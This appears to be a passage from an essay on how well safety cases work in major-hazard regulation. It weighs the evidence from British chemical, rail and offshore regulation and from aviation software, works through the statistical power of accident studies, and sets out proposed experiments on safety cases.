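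The design was much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the first stage came too early to measure the effect of the reports. The new entrants had to submit their reports in February 2002, and the incident figures ran from April 1996 to March 2002. Some sites may have improved while preparing their reports, but the figures covered almost no time after submission.

The same problem affects an earlier result. A year after the COMAH regulations took effect, HSE admitted that they appeared to have had no significant impact on the number of serious accidents, according to Brightmine's *COMAH Regulations leave accident rates undisturbed*. At that point, the new entrants' reports were not due for nearly two more years.

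HSE's *Safety report regime* gives the results of the operator survey, which sent questionnaires to 303 sites. Half replied, including 66% of the new entrants. Ninety percent of respondents had changed how they managed major hazards because of the regulations, and 55% said that without the regulations the changes would not have happened or would have taken much longer. Writing a report helped sites find out what needed changing, but it could delay the changes. In its summary, HSE calls the judgement on value for money "finely balanced".

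Operators reported these changes themselves, and a site can change its procedures without becoming safer. The survey also covered lower-tier sites, so some of the changes may have come from other parts of the regulations.

HSE commissioned a wider study of costs and benefits, *Impact evaluation of the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 1999*. Sujan and colleagues report that this 2006 study found no direct evidence that the regulations had reduced accident risks. However, the previous regulations, from 1984, had already required the most hazardous sites to produce safety reports. For those sites, a before-and-after comparison would measure the effect of a stricter duty, not of introducing safety reports.

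### Trends on the railways and offshore

Britain introduced safety cases on its railways in 1994, at the same time as privatisation. A 2007 study by Andrew Evans, summarised by Sujan and colleagues, found that significant train accidents per distance travelled kept falling steadily through the change. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to maintain the trend while the break-up of the industry worked against it. The steady fall is consistent with two opposite effects of similar size, but also with neither change having any effect.

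The end of the requirement in 2006 provides another weak test. A passenger died in the derailment at Grayrigg in February 2007, and no other passenger died in a main line train accident until the derailment at Carmont in August 2020. Safety evidently did not collapse when train operators stopped writing safety cases. But they still had to assess and control their risks, and by then the network had equipment to stop trains that passed red signals.

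In a more recent HSE review of the offshore rules, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, Burger (2019) set out to establish, among other things, whether the risks of major accidents had fallen. To answer this, he asked people whether they agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to manage those risks. Twenty of the 21 company respondents agreed, as did 12 of 14 workforce safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. Burger concluded that the rules were still fit for purpose, and the UK government (2020) signed off his review as a "fair and proportionate assessment".

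The answers show strong support among people who work under the system, but they are not evidence about accidents. Most of these people also could not easily compare it with another system, because British platforms had needed safety cases for over 25 years. The one company respondent who disagreed wrote that the whole safety management system controls the hazards, not "one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this view little weight because nobody else in the survey expressed it, although people in his workshops and interviews also said that safety cases kept getting bigger and harder to use.

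On costs, the review has actual figures. Moving 320 installations to the 2015 rules cost companies about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 each.

Evidence from Australia and New Zealand has the same weakness. "Has the Safety Case Failed?", a 2010 conference paper by Fitzgerald, Breen and Patrick, found shortcomings in how the oil and gas industry applied safety cases. According to Sujan and colleagues, it also found that people still accepted the approach as the most effective one. APPEA, the Australian petroleum industry's association, says that accidents have declined over the long term while hours worked have risen, and attributes this to the industry's efforts. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from safety cases rather than newer equipment or better training.

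### The Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea

U.S. interest in the British system grew after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported that the North Sea's safety record suggested the British approach could have major advantages. According to Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US*, William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the spill, said the Gulf's fatality rate was five times the North Sea's, even though conditions in the North Sea are harsher.

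Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, named offshore oil in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) as an industry that had adopted safety cases and experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her. He helped to develop the British offshore rules and the Australian regulator, so he was partly defending his own work. The British figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules, so they can't show accident rates before the rules.

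Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. If Leveson meant that offshore oil has more accidents than other industries, that may be because drilling for oil is more dangerous. Reilly's comparison is better because it covers the same industry in two places, but the North Sea includes Norwegian waters, where the goal-based rules don't require a British-style safety case. A fatality rate also includes deaths from falls and dropped loads, and Wilkinson points out that figures on such personal injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a major fire or explosion.

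### How much data a test would need

After the Piper Alpha disaster, companies changed equipment as well as documents. Subsea isolation systems can cut off the gas in a pipeline before it feeds a fire on a platform. Companies had installed only 10 of them in the North Sea before the disaster. They later added 57 more, at a cost of more than £250 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. If fewer people died in fires afterwards, these systems might be the reason. But companies had used safety assessments to decide which platforms needed them, so even perfect accident records could not fully separate the effect of the equipment from that of the analysis.

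Major accidents are also too rare for a quick test. Suppose one happens every 1,000 installation-years, where an installation-year is one platform or rig operating for a year, and that safety cases halve this rate. A researcher compares two equal periods, before and after the change, and expects *N* accidents in the first and *N*/2 in the second. The expected fall is *N*/2, and chance alone would make the difference vary with a standard deviation of about √(1.5*N*). To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the researcher needs the fall to be 2.8 times as large as the standard deviation:

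*N*/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5*N*), so *N* ≈ 47.

At a rate of one accident per 1,000 installation-years, 47 accidents would be expected in 47,000 installation-years. With Britain's 320 installations, collecting that much data would take about 147 years before the change and another 147 after it, and nothing else could change in the meantime.

Oil and gas leaks are much more common. If each installation had one reportable leak every two years, the researcher would need only 94 installation-years in each period, which 320 installations would provide in under four months. A real study would take longer, because leaks vary with the season and with the platform's age and output. Researchers comparing Britain with Norway, Australia or the United States would also have to make sure the countries counted the same kinds of leak.

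A fall in leaks would still be indirect evidence. A company might stop many small leaks from worn fittings without reducing the chance that a large pipeline bursts.

### Confirmation bias and the alternative of detailed rules

Leveson's criticism of safety cases does not depend on accident rates. Like Greenblatt, she thinks they encourage confirmation bias, including in the regulator, who may adopt the company's way of thinking instead of challenging it. For example, if a company argues that a fuel leak can't cause a fire because a nearby pipe is cool, a reviewer might check the temperature of the pipe and never ask what else could ignite the fuel.

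Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. An article in MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* warns of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe, and little of it making the system safe. The article gives the Nimrod as an example.

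Ladkin (2014), in a post on a system safety mailing list, asked why the same bias would not affect the engineers who approve airliner designs for the American authorities. These engineers also work from the manufacturer's evidence, and some are its employees. Bias is therefore not peculiar to safety cases. But safety cases could be more vulnerable to it, because their writers usually choose the claims, whereas the approving engineers check a design against requirements that someone else wrote.

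Wilkinson replies that British and Australian regulators know about confirmation bias and so challenge the safety cases they receive. These challenges work only if the regulators do them well.

Some critics would prefer more detailed standards. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) summarises a 2010 argument by Alan Wassyng and colleagues that engineers would do better to develop and follow highly prescriptive standards for each type of product. Leveson similarly compared safety cases with the US Navy's approach to nuclear submarines. Wilkinson thinks detailed rules suit the submarines because one organisation runs a fleet with only a few designs. Offshore installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, belong to many companies and often have a unique design.

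Wassyng's proposal may be better than a safety case for the tenth model of an infusion pump, but it is little help with products too new to have a standard.

Defenders of safety cases point out that detailed standards lack evidence too. Wilkinson says that such rules imply that people will be safe if they comply, which is as hard to prove as the claim in a safety case. For example, DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical of the four grades of software that Rushby (2017) lists, and 26 for the least critical. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, says that engineers need some idea of what they lose at the lower grades, and a measure of how much. The excellent safety record of airliners suggests that the system as a whole works, but doesn't show how much each objective contributes.

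This reply puts the two approaches on a more equal footing, but it doesn't justify the cost of either.

### Whether regulators can review the cases

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed bringing safety cases to the United States. Her *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011) says British offshore safety cases are typically several hundred pages long. According to Sujan and colleagues, she argued that the American regulator lacked the resources for such a system. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* also rejects the British model. It recommends funding regulators adequately and moving them to an agency whose mission is to crack down on companies that behave badly.

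Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who supports safety cases, agrees about the resources. In *Explaining “Safety Case”* (2012), he writes that many governments have wrongly assumed that passing a safety case law is enough. In his view, safety case systems have worked well only with a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator. Its staff have to judge whether a company has chosen the right safeguards, then visit the site to check that they work. Staff must also be able to talk to company risk managers as equals, which requires much higher pay than regulators usually get.

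Hopkins quotes James Watson, the director of the American offshore regulator, who said in 2012, "We will do very few audits ourselves." Watson wanted companies to manage themselves and feared that they would otherwise leave safety to the government. Steinzor considers a weak regulator a reason to reject safety cases, while Hopkins would strengthen the regulator before adopting them.

Hopkins uses the Nimrod as an example of what happens without outside scrutiny, because no external regulator examined its safety case. This reasonably explains that failure, but it makes his general claim hard to test. If a country with safety cases has a serious accident, a defender can always say that its regulator was not good enough. Britain differed from the United States in having both safety cases and, by Wilkinson's account, higher-status and better-paid regulators, so comparing the two countries can't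 show which made the difference. A strong regulator might do just as well with detailed rules.

Some of the power that people attribute to safety cases also comes from the legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Hopkins writes that after the Texas City refinery disaster, American officials proposed to fine BP $87 million for failing to reduce certain risks. BP argued that one of the standards involved, for relief valve performance, was only a "recommended practice" and so not mandatory. Under the British duty, BP would have had to argue about whether better valves were reasonably practicable. But a country can adopt that duty without requiring safety cases, as Britain did for most workplaces in 1974.

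Regulators' capacity is a concern even where safety cases are well established. Sujan and colleagues found that aviation regulators might struggle to find enough people with the right knowledge to review them. *Better practice and the effectiveness of NOPSA* (Bills and Agostini, 2009), an inquiry into Australia's offshore regulator, has a chapter on the regulator's resources and staffing.

Burger's figures allow a rough comparison of the effort spent writing safety cases and reviewing them. For the move to the 2015 offshore rules, the regulator charged about £2.6 million for its assessments, or roughly £8,000 per installation. Companies spent more than 16 times as much. That ratio may be reasonable, since the inspectors already knew most of the installations, but they had to cover a lot of company work in each hour of review.

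### Experiments and confidence scores

An experiment could test some of the claimed benefits without waiting for accidents. For example, researchers could plant a flaw in the design of a machine, then give half of a group of engineers a safety case and the other half ordinary reports with the same information. If 40% of the engineers with reports and 60% of those with the safety case found the flaw, the study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With several flaws in each document, fewer people might be enough.

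Such a study would be far easier than collecting centuries of accident records. It would show whether people notice more problems, but not whether their company fixes them. Still, advocates claim that structured thinking and clear communication are among the main benefits of safety cases. Sujan and colleagues called for controlled experiments in 2016, and Habli and colleagues still listed the lack of control studies as an obstacle in 2020.

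Researchers who invent numerical confidence scores have also relied on examples more than tests. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway first published their study of these methods as a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). According to Rushby, they examined 12 proposed methods. They wrote in the report that they knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used it, and many practitioners have similar doubts. The inventors usually presented one example with a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past systems.

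A deliberately simple method shows why one example is not enough. Suppose a claim depends on three sub-claims, all of which must be true, and the method takes the average of the analyst's confidence in each. If the analyst is 90% confident in all three, the average is 90%, which looks plausible. If new evidence then proves one of them false, the average is still

(90% + 90% + 0%) ÷ 3 = 60%,

although the main claim no longer has any support.

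A safer approach is to calculate the lowest and highest values that the laws of probability allow. With 90% confidence in each of three sub-claims, each has a 10% chance of being false. The chance that all three are true is then 70% (100% − 3 × 10%) if no two are ever false together, and 90% if they are always false together. When one sub-claim is false, the result correctly drops to zero. At least one newer method uses bounds of this kind and avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway found. That makes it more consistent, but researchers would still have to test whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

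### What researchers have proposed

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, which has done much to develop and promote safety cases, but they call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak and warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy". They add that hardly anyone has measured whether other safety activities work either, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

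The most relevant earlier study Habli and colleagues found was a 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart and colleagues. It collected seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they offer an efficient route to certification. The report relied on interviews and on published literature, little of which was systematic. Habli and colleagues consider the seven claims too broad to test directly.

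They recommend that researchers first explain, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to prevent accidents. For example, writing the argument might reveal a contradiction, which the writer reports to the designers, who then change the system. Researchers could then look for the step that fails. The designers might ignore the writer because they doubt the writer's competence, for instance, and a clearer diagram would not fix that.

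Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare three ways of showing that the software is safe: a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how well engineers understood the ways software failures could contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

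Habli and colleagues hypothesize that the effect of a more rigorous and clearer safety argument depends on how new the system is. They suggest it would make very little difference for conventional software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. For software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport, they suggest it would reduce safety events, although too much formal notation could make the argument harder for people to discuss. If they are right, safety cases are most useful where standards are missing and least useful where companies write them mainly to show compliance.

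The full study would be expensive, and companies are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results. Habli and colleagues therefore think it more practical to observe safety cases on real projects. Later interviews, including those by Stålhane and Myklebust and by Diemert and colleagues, have shown more about how engineers write and check safety cases, which is part of what Habli and colleagues asked for. The interviews did not measure whether the resulting systems had fewer accidents.
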